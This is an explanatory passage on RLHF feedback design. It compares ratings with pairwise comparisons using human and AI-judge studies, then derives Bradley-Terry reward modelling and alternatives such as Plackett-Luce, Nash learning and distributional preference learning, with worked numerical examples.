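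The theory does not determine exactly how much less noisy comparisons must be. The upper bound above is at least 400,000 times the lower one, which leaves a wide range of cases undecided. Shah and colleagues recommend testing both formats in a small trial on items whose true values are known. Summaries and advice usually have no known true values, so researchers instead measure how consistently people judge them.

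The rating formula also assumes that the noise in different ratings is independent. But a strict rater's scores all err low, so averaging more of them does not remove the error. Assigning many raters at random helps, but their differences in leniency then add to $\sigma_c^2$.

### The 2017 test with synthetic scores

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons mainly because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for the simulated robots and the new behaviours such as the backflip. They reported this as an observation and gave no measurements.

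"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested whether a reward model learns better from comparisons or from ratings. A program with access to the task's true reward provided the labels instead of a person. In one version, it labelled which of two clips had the higher total reward. In the other, it gave the total reward for a clip, and the reward model learned to predict that number by minimising squared error.

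On the robotics tasks, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores. The researchers attributed this to the wide variation in reward size in these tasks, which makes the exact totals hard to predict. They avoided this difficulty in the Atari games by clipping the rewards so that little more than the sign remained. The two formats still performed quite differently on individual Atari games, but neither was consistently better.

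The program that gave the feedback never made a mistake or changed its standards, so human inconsistency cannot explain the results. Comparisons worked better than scores on the robotics tasks, even though the scores contained strictly more information. That advantage may not carry over to language models, because a person's ratings on a seven-point scale cannot vary as widely as a robot's total rewards.

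The value of a comparison also depends on how much a person sees. Christiano and colleagues found that training on single frames instead of clips would have taken many more comparisons to reach the same performance. Longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame. People spent much of their time on very short clips working out what was happening, but for longer clips, judging time grew roughly in line with length. The team chose the shortest clips in that longer range.

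### How consistent are human judges?

Zhao and colleagues compared the two formats directly in a study of paintings. Five experts judged each of three sets of 50 paintings on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. They rated every painting, took two days off, then compared pairs of the same paintings, with ties allowed. Altogether they gave 3,750 ratings and 45,900 comparisons.

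The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Kendall's $W$, which measures how closely several rankings match on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. It was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and criterion.

This measure favors comparisons, however. An expert's ranking from ratings used one score per painting, while the ranking from comparisons used about 24 judgments of each painting, which averages out some of the noise. A fairer test is to convert the ratings into choices on the same pairs and measure agreement on each pair. Comparisons have a smaller but still clear advantage on this test. Fleiss' $\kappa$, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for ratings. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when comparing and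 on 28.7% when the choices came from ratings.

Comparing also took the experts much longer, about 108 hours in total against about 7 for rating, because there were far more pairs than paintings. Each expert's median time was between 21 and 28 seconds for a comparison and between 12 and 46 seconds for a rating. The experts always rated the paintings first, so they knew them better by the time they compared them.

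*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports a similar result for people judging how well captions describe images. Comparing was faster than rating, and participants agreed with each other more when comparing, though there were only eight of them.

Comparisons can be noisy even when they produce more agreement than ratings. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to each of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to their personal history and one without. When ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later, they preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% for pairs where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better", but that difference could be chance in a sample this small. The study had no rating condition, so it doesn't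 show whether ratings would have been steadier.

The clearest human evidence for ratings comes from machine translation. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) compared five-point ratings of translations with pairwise preferences, measuring how well annotators agreed with one another and with their own earlier judgments. The two formats were about equally reliable, and standardised ratings were the most reliable of all. A model that estimated translation quality also learned and generalised most easily from ratings. The researchers trained such a model on ratings of only 800 translations and used it for RL, which improved the translation system by more than one point on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations.

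This result directly challenges the calibration argument, because standardising is meant to correct for raters using the scale differently, and here it worked. The source sentence may have helped, since it gives raters a firmer standard for judging a translation than they would have for advice or a poem. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Song and colleagues in which translation annotators agreed more when they worked on two translations side by side than when they marked errors in one at a time. The two studies do not contradict each other, because marking errors is a different task from giving an overall score.

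Ratings and comparisons can also disagree about which response is better. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both for responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. The preferences implied by human ratings differed from the human comparisons for 59.4% of 500 pairs.

The two formats agreed on 40.6% of all pairs, not far above the 33% that chance would produce. Most of the mismatches were pairs that tied under one format but had a winner under the other. The formats gave opposite winners in only 14.2% of all pairs, but that is about a third of the pairs that had a winner under both.

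Some of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons has little to do with format. Bansal and colleagues also checked human comparisons against the majority verdict of three other people and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side said "equal". Under the same rule, agreement between ratings and comparisons is about 63%. So switching format changed the verdict roughly as much as asking other people in the same format did.

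Bansal and colleagues suspected that people also pay attention to different things when they compare responses than when they rate them. When ratings and comparisons disagreed, the two responses were closer in quality, which leaves more room for people to weigh accuracy, detail or style differently. In one example, people who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated them marked the denser one down for being dense and not following the instructions.

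The choice of format also affected evaluation. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both from GPT-3.5-Turbo. Alpaca then wrote 64 responses to each instruction, and each reward model picked the best. When people compared the picks with responses from a stronger model, the comparison-trained reward model raised Alpaca's win rate from 33.9% to 45.1%, while the rating-trained one raised it to 39.2%. When people rated the responses instead, the comparison-trained model's large lead disappeared, with a gain of 4.3 points against 5 for the rating-trained one, a tiny difference. Using comparisons for both training and evaluation may therefore exaggerate their benefits.

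### Do AI judges behave in the same way?

Many developers now use language models as judges, which makes it cheap to collect many judgments. An AI judge may not have the same weaknesses as a person, so we cannot tell from evidence about people whether comparisons or ratings suit it better.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether irrelevant features influence AI judges more in one format than in the other. Let $y$ be a response, $y_f$ the same response with an added feature $f$, such as a confident tone, and $p$ the criterion that the judge is supposed to apply. A judge $R$ is distracted if

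$$R(y \mid x, p) \neq R(y_f \mid x, p) \quad\text{although}\quad p(y) = p(y_f).$$

The judge's verdict changes even though the answer's quality on the stated criterion stays the same. The judges were four open models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. In the first test, each judge chose between two answers from MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations. A language model then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged, including any errors. When the judges looked again, they switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when comparing the two answers and about 9% when scoring each from 1 to 7. The three kinds of rewriting had nearly the same effect.

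In an open-ended conversation, a more confident or more polite answer may be better. A second test reduced this doubt with formatting instructions that a program could check, such as a required number of paragraphs. Both responses followed every instruction, so a perfect judge would call them equal. The models gave identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons.

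A judge that gives almost everything the same score would also pass this test, so Tripathi and colleagues added responses that broke one, two or three of the instructions. Without distractors, both formats usually identified the response that followed the instructions. When the faulty response was more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that response broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of scores stayed stable. The advantage of scoring therefore did not come only from giving different responses similar scores.

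When the researchers made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose considerably in rankings based on comparisons and moved less in rankings based on scores.

The likely cause is that putting two answers side by side draws attention to any difference between them, including irrelevant ones. The same could happen with people, but Tripathi and colleagues did not test human judges. They also left out GPT models and did not prompt the judge models to reason before answering, so newer judges that do reason may be less affected by irrelevant differences.

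Other work finds that comparisons are better for AI judges, at least for some qualities. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) had two AI judges assess six candidate responses in each of 300 situations. On two traits of the advice, the judges' estimates of how each candidate stood relative to the others correlated at 0.71 when they compared candidates directly and at 0.36 when they scored them separately. A standard formula, due to Spearman and Brown, gives the reliability of an average of $m$ judgments when a single judgment has reliability $r$:

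$$r_m = \frac{m\,r}{1 + (m-1)\,r}.$$

Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about seven judgments per candidate with separate scores and 1.6 with comparisons. The comparisons also matched the majority view of human judges 73% of the time, compared with 63% to 69% for separate scores.

Agreement between two AI judges is weak evidence on its own, because the same irrelevant feature may mislead both. The match with human rankings is more convincing. But the advantage of comparisons did not extend to every criterion. When the judges assessed the general quality of the advice, separate scores were already more reliable than they had been for the two traits. A format can therefore suit a judge for one criterion but not another, even within a single project.

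GPT-3.5-Turbo, the AI judge in Bansal and colleagues' work, often failed to pick a winner in either format. It rated most responses 5 or 6, so its ratings produced ties in 57.4% of pairs. Its comparisons produced ties in 47.1%, partly because the researchers showed each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the model changed its answer. Across about 42,000 pairs, the two formats gave different results 58% of the time, but opposite winners only 8.9% of the time.

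### Does training need strength of preference?

Even a perfectly consistent comparison leaves out how much better one response is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that this information is necessary for choosing the best model. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, while another improves the style of answers to two other prompts. Counting wins favours the second model by two to one, even though most people would prefer the first.

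In their proof, two models differ on just two prompts, and each model is better on one of them. Two developers disagree about which prompt matters more but agree on which response is better for each, so they would supply identical comparisons. An algorithm given only such comparisons, however many, must choose the same model for both developers, so one of them will get the wrong model.

The result concerns comparisons between responses to the same prompt, which is the usual kind in RLHF. Comparing the two complete models would settle the question, but Whitfill and Slocum suggest that this could take someone weeks.

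The Bradley-Terry model partly addresses this by estimating how much better one response is from how often people choose it over the other. Whitfill and Slocum reply that frequency is a poor guide to importance. Nearly everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over the same response with one, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice, but the medical difference matters much more. Most datasets also contain only one judgment per pair, which isn't enough to estimate a frequency directly.

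Ordinary ratings do not necessarily solve the problem. The step from 1 to 2 on a rating scale may not mean the same as the step from 6 to 7, and a 5 is not five times as good as a 1. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked people how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. If $w_i$ is the stated amount for replacing $y_i$ with $y_i'$ on prompt $x_i$, the reward model minimises

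$$\sum_i \big( r(x_i, y_i') - r(x_i, y_i) - w_i \big)^2,$$

so that differences in reward match the amounts. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgments, and said that each took roughly 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison.

Asking people for prices brings back a form of the calibration problem, since some people name higher prices than others. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by the spread of those amounts, which assumes that all the labellers care about the improvements to a similar degree on average. The payments were also hypothetical.

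They tested the idea in three ways, using direct preference optimisation (DPO) with plain comparisons and a modified version that uses the amounts.

- In the first test, labellers judged three prompts on which two models differed, then said which model they preferred overall. The method that used amounts selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for plain comparisons.
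- In the second, an existing reward model played the part of the human. Training on its exact reward differences produced 50% more reward than training on its comparisons.
- In the third, they trained on the real amounts. On held-out pairs, the two methods picked the preferred response about equally often, 51.6% of the time with amounts and 51.1% without. When each pair counted in proportion to its stated value, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. On pairs that differed mainly in style, plain comparisons did better, with 66.7% against 55.6%.

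The first result is the most direct, and it shows that strength matters and that plain comparisons usually suffice. The second test used simulated labels with no noise, so it gives an upper estimate of the benefit. The third supports the claim that amounts shift a model's focus towards important prompts, but the unweighted scores were barely above chance for both methods. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that measures wins against GPT-4, the method with amounts won 5.9% of the time and the one without won 3.8%, so both models were weak.

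A simpler way to record strength is to ask for a graded comparison. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale with no tie option, which Anthropic used in early work. Each answer is a single number describing the difference between two responses, so a rater's general leniency still cancels out. Developers often discard the strength of the preference and train only on which response the rater preferred.

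### Choosing a format

Comparisons are most useful when many people each judge a few responses to the same prompt, because each person then provides too little data to correct for how they use a rating scale. They also help most when the criterion is vague. In the study of paintings, the difference in agreement among judges between comparisons and ratings was largest for overall quality and artistic conception and smallest for colour.

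Ratings work better when each person judges many items against a clear standard, as in the translation study, or when an AI judge is likely to reward style. They are also necessary when a developer wants to know whether a response is good enough to use because, as Lambert points out, the better response in a comparison may still be wrong.

Either format can require fewer judgments, depending on the number of items. Two responses to a prompt need two ratings but only one comparison, while 50 items need 50 ratings but form 1,225 possible pairs. A project does not have to compare every pair. When Zhao and colleagues checked this with an AI judge, half of the pairs gave almost the same ranking as all of them, with a correlation of 0.986. But the comparisons must link all the items, directly or through others. If people compare A only with B and C only with D, the data can't show whether A is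 better than C.

The simplest way to combine the two formats is to collect ratings and convert them into pairs. Zephyr, a 2023 chat model, was trained on pairs made this way from UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of scored responses. Each pair matched the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. This suits training methods that expect comparisons, but if different raters scored the two responses, the pair still has the calibration problem.

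Zhao and colleagues used ratings only to fix the scale. For each type of painting and each criterion, they chose three to six anchors, paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on. Comparisons then determined the order of all the paintings, and the anchors tied that order to scores from 1 to 5. With anchors, two methods of converting comparisons into scores gave nearly the same result, differing by 0.157 points on average, compared with 0.282 without them.

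Another hybrid changes ratings that contradict comparisons. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had an AI model both score and compare videos of robots at work. The scores reversed the order given by the comparisons in 20.15% of cases. Their method keeps the comparisons and alters the scores as little as possible. Suppose the comparisons rank four videos from worst to best, and the scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The middle two scores are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, 2.5, rounded up to 3, which gives 1, 3, 3 and 5.

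This is guaranteed to remove every reversal from the training data, but the new scores are more accurate only if the comparisons were right. Wang and colleagues had some reason to trust the comparisons, because they matched human experts' rankings of the videos better than the AI models' scores did. If a judge preferred whichever answer sounded more confident, the same procedure would replace good scores with worse ones.

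## How do comparisons become a numerical reward?

A comparison records only which of two responses a person preferred, but the RL stage needs a number for every response. RLHF usually converts comparisons into numbers with the 1952 Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every response has a hidden score and that people usually choose the response with the higher score. Training then adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

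### Hidden scores plus noise

Suppose a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a fixed score $r(x,y)$, but a reader perceives that score plus a random error $\varepsilon$. The reader prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ if

$$r(x,y_1) + \varepsilon_1 > r(x,y_2) + \varepsilon_2, \quad\text{or}\quad \varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1 < r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

How often this happens depends on the distribution of the errors. *Ludometrics* (2018), which applies the model to players in games, uses the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The difference between two independent Gumbel errors follows the logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula:

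$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance of preferring $y_1$, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

Errors that follow the normal distribution lead to the Thurstone model instead. If the errors for the two responses have variances $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$, the probability is

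$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets the two formulas side by side and argues for a reward model that assumes neither shape.

The error can come from one person's inconsistency or from a lasting disagreement between two people, and both can produce the same formula. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) treats the error as the bias of whichever annotator judges the pair.

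### What a training step does

Let $y^+$ be the response that a person chose and $y^-$ the one that lost. The reward model $r_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big).$$

Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person made. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 90%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 2.30 if it was 10%. Writing $p$ for the probability, the gradient of one term is

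$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -(1-p)\,\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y^+) - \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y^-)\big].$$

A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. The size of the adjustment is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the right answer. If $p$ was 90%, this factor is 0.1, and if $p$ was only 10%, it is nine times as large. The labels don't include scores, so the scores come entirely from these adjustments.

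### An example with three summaries

Suppose people compare summaries A and B ten times and choose A eight times. The eight wins push A's score up relative to B's with a total force of $8(1-p)$, and the two losses push it down with a force of $2p$. The forces balance at $p = 0.8$. The gap that produces this probability is the logarithm of the odds:

$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1.39.$$

If B beats C in seven comparisons out of ten, then $r_B - r_C = \log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. Setting C's score to 0 puts B at 0.85 and A at 2.23. The model therefore predicts that A beats C with probability $\sigma(2.23) = 0.90$, even though nobody compared the two directly.

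This prediction depends more on the model than on the exact shape of the noise. The Thurstone model, fitted to the same results, predicts 91%. Sampling error is a bigger worry, because a summary that wins eight of ten comparisons could have a true win rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%. If A had won all ten comparisons with B, the loss would keep falling as the gap between their rewards grew, so no finite gap would minimize it.

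Now suppose people also compare A and C ten times, and A wins only six. No scores can reproduce all three win rates, because if A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A should beat C 90% of the time. The best fit is a compromise, with A at 0.99, B at 0.28 and C at 0.

| Pair | Observed | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 80% | 67% |
| B beats C | 70% | 57% |
| A beats C | 60% | 73% |

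The fit is wrong about every pair, but it matches each summary's total wins (14 for A, 9 for B and 7 for C). The totals match in general when every response can have its own score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this result to Zermelo and show that the fitted scores therefore rank responses by how often each beats a randomly chosen alternative, which is a voting rule called the Borda count.

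*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry model can fit comparison data perfectly if and only if each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a positive strength $h(x,y)$ such that the odds of $y$ beating $y'$ equal $h(x,y)/h(x,y')$. If no such strengths exist, training finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the observed ones in KL divergence, with more weight on pairs that occur more often in the data.

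One way of building a dataset satisfies the condition automatically. If a developer draws all the winners from one source and all the losers from another, independently for each prompt, the perfect score is

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)},$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities of the response under the two sources. But a perfect fit does not make this a measure of quality. It measures how typical a response is of the "good" source, including any habits of style that have nothing to do with being good.

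### Giving a language model a single output

As with InstructGPT, developers usually make a reward model by replacing a language model's last layer with a small one that has a single output, called a scalar head. The model reads the prompt and the response together, and by the last token it has built up a long list of numbers, $\phi(x,y)$, that represents the whole text. The head multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up:

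$$r(x,y) = \eta^\top \phi(x,y).$$

The list has 4,096 entries in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3. The same network processes each response in a pair separately, and the loss depends only on the difference between the two outputs. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that if the representation stayed fixed, this would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two lists of features. But training adjusts the entire network. According to Lambert, it usually makes only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

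Each of the three summaries had its own score, which could be adjusted independently. A network instead computes scores from a response's features, so it can score responses that appear in no comparison.

### Rankings, ties and margins

The InstructGPT team applied the same loss to the pairs from its labellers' rankings. Because the pairs from one ranking are closely related, shuffling them among the other data made the reward model overfit. The team therefore kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaged their losses, so a long ranking counted no more than a short one.

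The Plackett-Luce model handles a ranking whole. It treats ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

With the original scores of 2.23, 0.85 and 0, A comes first with probability 0.74, and B then beats C with probability 0.70, so the order A, B, C has probability 0.52. For two responses, the formula is the same as in the Bradley-Terry model. Starling, an early open chat model, used a loss of this kind.

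Christiano and colleagues treated a tie as half a win for each side. The loss for a tie is $-\tfrac12\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. This loss is smallest when the scores are equal.

The loss can also account for how strongly a person preferred the winner. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin $m$ from the gap $\Delta$, giving $-\log\sigma(\Delta - m)$, so a strongly preferred response had to lead by more to reach the same loss. In Lambert's example, responses rated 5 and 2 would have a margin of 3. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it brought diminishing improvements.

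### What the comparisons leave open

Predictions depend only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding 100 to the score of every response to one prompt doesn't change them. The data therefore cannot determine this constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. If an answer to a medical question scores 5 and a requested poem scores 2, the scores do not show that the medical answer is better.

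For a language model that writes one response per prompt, the constant does no harm in principle. If $c(x)$ is the amount added for prompt $x$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) + c(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\big],$$

and the last term is the same for every policy. In a game it can matter. A clip's score in the 2017 system was the sum of the predicted rewards at each step, and the two clips in a pair were equally long, so a constant added to every step cancelled out of the comparison. But an agent that can prolong or end an episode would collect more or less of that constant. Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards to an average of zero, which settles the constant by convention and not by evidence.

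The scale is arbitrary too. If the noise in people's judgments and the gaps between scores both double, people make the same choices. Bradley-Terry removes this ambiguity by fixing the size of the noise, so that an 80% win rate means a gap of 1.39. With twice the noise, it would mean a gap of 2.77. The choice of scale affects the RL stage, where doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the KL penalty.

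### Errors that do not shrink

According to the Bradley-Terry formula, people almost never make mistakes when the difference is obvious. At a gap of 5, the chance of choosing the worse response is 0.7%. Real people sometimes press the wrong button or stop paying attention, however large the gap. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = 0.9\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.05.$$

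The probability now stays between 5% and 95%, which limits the effect of a mistaken choice. If the gap is 5 and the person chooses the worse response, the original loss pushes the scores together with a force of 0.99, almost the maximum, while the corrected loss pushes with a force of 0.11. The correction changes little on ordinary data. The prediction that A beats C goes from 90% to 89%.

Using the same 10% for every rater is a rough assumption, since some raters are more careful than others. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives each rater a separate probability of answering according to the Bradley-Terry model and estimates it from the data.

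### Cycles

A single score per response also rules out cycles, because if A scores above B and B above C, A must score above C. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three people together produce a cycle, even though each of them gives the responses D, E and F definite scores and always chooses the higher one.

| Response | First person | Second person | Third person |
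|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| E | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| F | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The first and third people prefer D to E, the second and third prefer E to F, and the first and second prefer F to D. Each of these choices has two-thirds of the votes, so each requires a gap of $\log 2 = 0.69$. Going round the cycle gives

$$(r_D - r_E) + (r_E - r_F) + (r_F - r_D) = 3 \times 0.69 = 2.08,$$

but the left side is always zero. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

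Adding a near-copy of E to the dataset can break even this tie. Suppose everyone judges the copy as they judge E. D beats both versions of E, so its average winning rate rises to 5/9, while F, which loses to both, falls to 4/9. The fitted reward now puts D first, though nobody's preferences have changed. This can easily happen because language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many near neighbours, but somebody still has to decide how similar responses must be to count as near.

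Psychologists have long disputed whether one person's preferences can form a cycle. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, say this happens when different qualities decide different comparisons, for example accuracy in one and style in another.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) provides direct evidence against a single scale for AI judges. It uses a stricter test than the absence of cycles. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Equal noise around a single score always produces this pattern. The 80%, 70% and 60% in the example above violate it, although A wins both of its comparisons. The paper reports significant violations, which sampling noise around one ranking does not explain, for every combination of language model and dataset tested, including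 gpt-oss-20b's choices in the Moral Machine dilemmas.

A reward model can represent cycles, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, if it gives each response a list of numbers instead of a single score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one such design, the General Preference Model, which combines two responses' lists into a number whose sign reverses when the responses are swapped. The lists can then place three responses around a circle so that each beats the next.

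### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues drop the score altogether. Their preference model reads two responses at once and estimates $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Nothing requires these probabilities to fit one scale. But without scores there is no highest reward to aim for, so training needs a different goal. They look for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

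$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

This is a game between two policies, and the solution is its Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy. No other policy beats the equilibrium policy $\pi^*$ more than half the time. For D, E and F, the solution is to produce each response a third of the time, as in rock, paper, scissors.

Maximising a reward is less stable here than using the Nash policy. If one of the three people represented slightly less than a third of the population, one response would have a slightly higher Bradley-Terry score, and a policy that only maximised reward would always produce that response. A small shift the other way would make it switch to another response. In both cases, the Nash policy would still produce each response about a third of the time.

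Maximizing average reward and winning comparisons can favor different policies, even when Bradley-Terry fits perfectly. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses that score 0, $\log 9$ and $\log 2$, where the policy must produce the first exactly twice as often as the second. Mixing the first two in that proportion earns an average reward of 0.73, because the second response's high score makes up for the first's low one. Always producing the third earns only 0.69, yet people prefer it to the mixture 50 times out of 99.

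Their main algorithm, Nash-MD, works as follows.

1. The current policy writes a response to a prompt.
2. An opponent writes another. The opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy, which is the model from which training started.
3. The preference model estimates how likely the first response is to win.
4. Training makes the first response more probable if it is likely to win and less probable if it is likely to lose, with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

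Munos and colleagues proved that, for a policy stored as a table of probabilities, this converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty included. They also tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The version whose opponent was one-eighth reference policy beat an ordinary RLHF model in 59.8% of comparisons, while the version that always played against the fixed reference policy won 14.8%. They presented the experiment as an illustration and warned that the comparison with RLHF was unfair because the two methods used different learned preference models.

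Halpern and colleagues give a stronger, theoretical argument. They assume that each person's satisfaction with a response lies between 0 and 1, and that people's choices follow Bradley-Terry with the satisfaction gap multiplied by a number $\eta$. They divide the highest possible average satisfaction by the average a method achieves, and judge the method by this ratio in the worst case. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below about $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. Nash learning reaches that limit. Maximising a Bradley-Terry reward without a KL penalty can give about twice that ratio or more.

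### Different people, one reward

People can disagree without forming a cycle, and the fitted reward may then describe none of them. Suppose half the readers prefer a short summary to a medium one and a medium one to a long one. The other half think the short one leaves out too much, and rank them medium, long, short. With equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, the pooled data look like this:

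| Pair | First group | Second group | Pooled | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium beats short | 0% | 100% | 50% | 68% |
| Short beats long | 100% | 0% | 50% | 68% |
| Medium beats long | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |

The fitted scores are 0.76 for medium, 0 for short and −0.76 for long. Neither group ranks the summaries in that order. The fitted model also assumes that everyone is a little unsure, although everyone is certain of their preferences.

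A medium summary is a reasonable compromise, and the Borda count tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable. The result is worse when a minority has much more at stake. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. If they make up 80% of users, responses that leave out the grant win 80% of comparisons and get a reward 1.39 higher. Training then removes information that the other 20% may need to afford college, even though it only mildly bores the majority.

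Siththaranjan and colleagues use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input. Here it is the user's income. They also point out that pooling gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences to sway the result, as voters sometimes do. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers discard even the 80% by taking a majority vote on each pair before training, which makes a narrow majority count as much as a unanimous one.

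Their remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested it on Anthropic's comparisons for training a chatbot, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The method detected the conflict between these criteria without prior information about it. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training, exploit this conflict. Judging uncertain responses more cautiously made the reward model much less likely to prefer the jailbroken ones. But a wide range of scores only shows that people disagree, and a developer still has to decide whose preferences to follow.

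Anonymous comparisons may not reveal whether people disagree. If a response wins half its comparisons, everyone may be indifferent, or two equal camps may feel strongly in opposite directions. One comparison per person cannot distinguish these cases, but asking each person the same question twice can, because members of a camp will repeat their answer while indifferent people will change theirs about half the time. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that two comparisons per person are enough, under certain conditions, to recover the whole mix of preferences in a population. Raheja and Pochhi report a similar result for rankings of three or more responses. Both methods need several judgments from the same person, so they cannot be used on a dataset that does not record who made each comparison.

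## Why can a reward model score outputs that nobody compared?

InstructGPT's reward model could score responses that nobody had judged, because those responses shared features with the ones people had compared. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as semi-supervised learning, in which labelled episodes train the reward model and the agent uses unlabelled ones to explore and improve. But several combinations of features usually fit the same comparisons, and they can lead to different scores for a new response.

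### Scores from shared features

In the earlier example, summary A led B by 1.39 and B led C by 0.85. Suppose A covers four key points of the article in 80 words and B covers two in 40 words. C is like B in both respects but contains an invented claim. A's lead over B then comes from two extra key points, so each is worth 0.69. An invented claim costs 0.85. If $k$ is the number of key points and $h$ the number of invented claims, the score is

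$$r = 0.69\,k - 0.85\,h + \text{constant}.$$

This formula also applies to summaries that nobody has compared. Summary D has four key points and one invented claim. It gains 1.39 over B for the key points and loses 0.85 for the invented claim, so it leads by 0.54 and should beat B 63% of the time. Summary E has five key points in 100 words. It leads A by 0.69, so it scores above every summary that people judged and should beat A 67% of the time.

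Both predictions assume that a key point has the same value whatever else the summary contains. The model can score D by combining amounts it has already seen, but to score E it has to extend the pattern beyond them.

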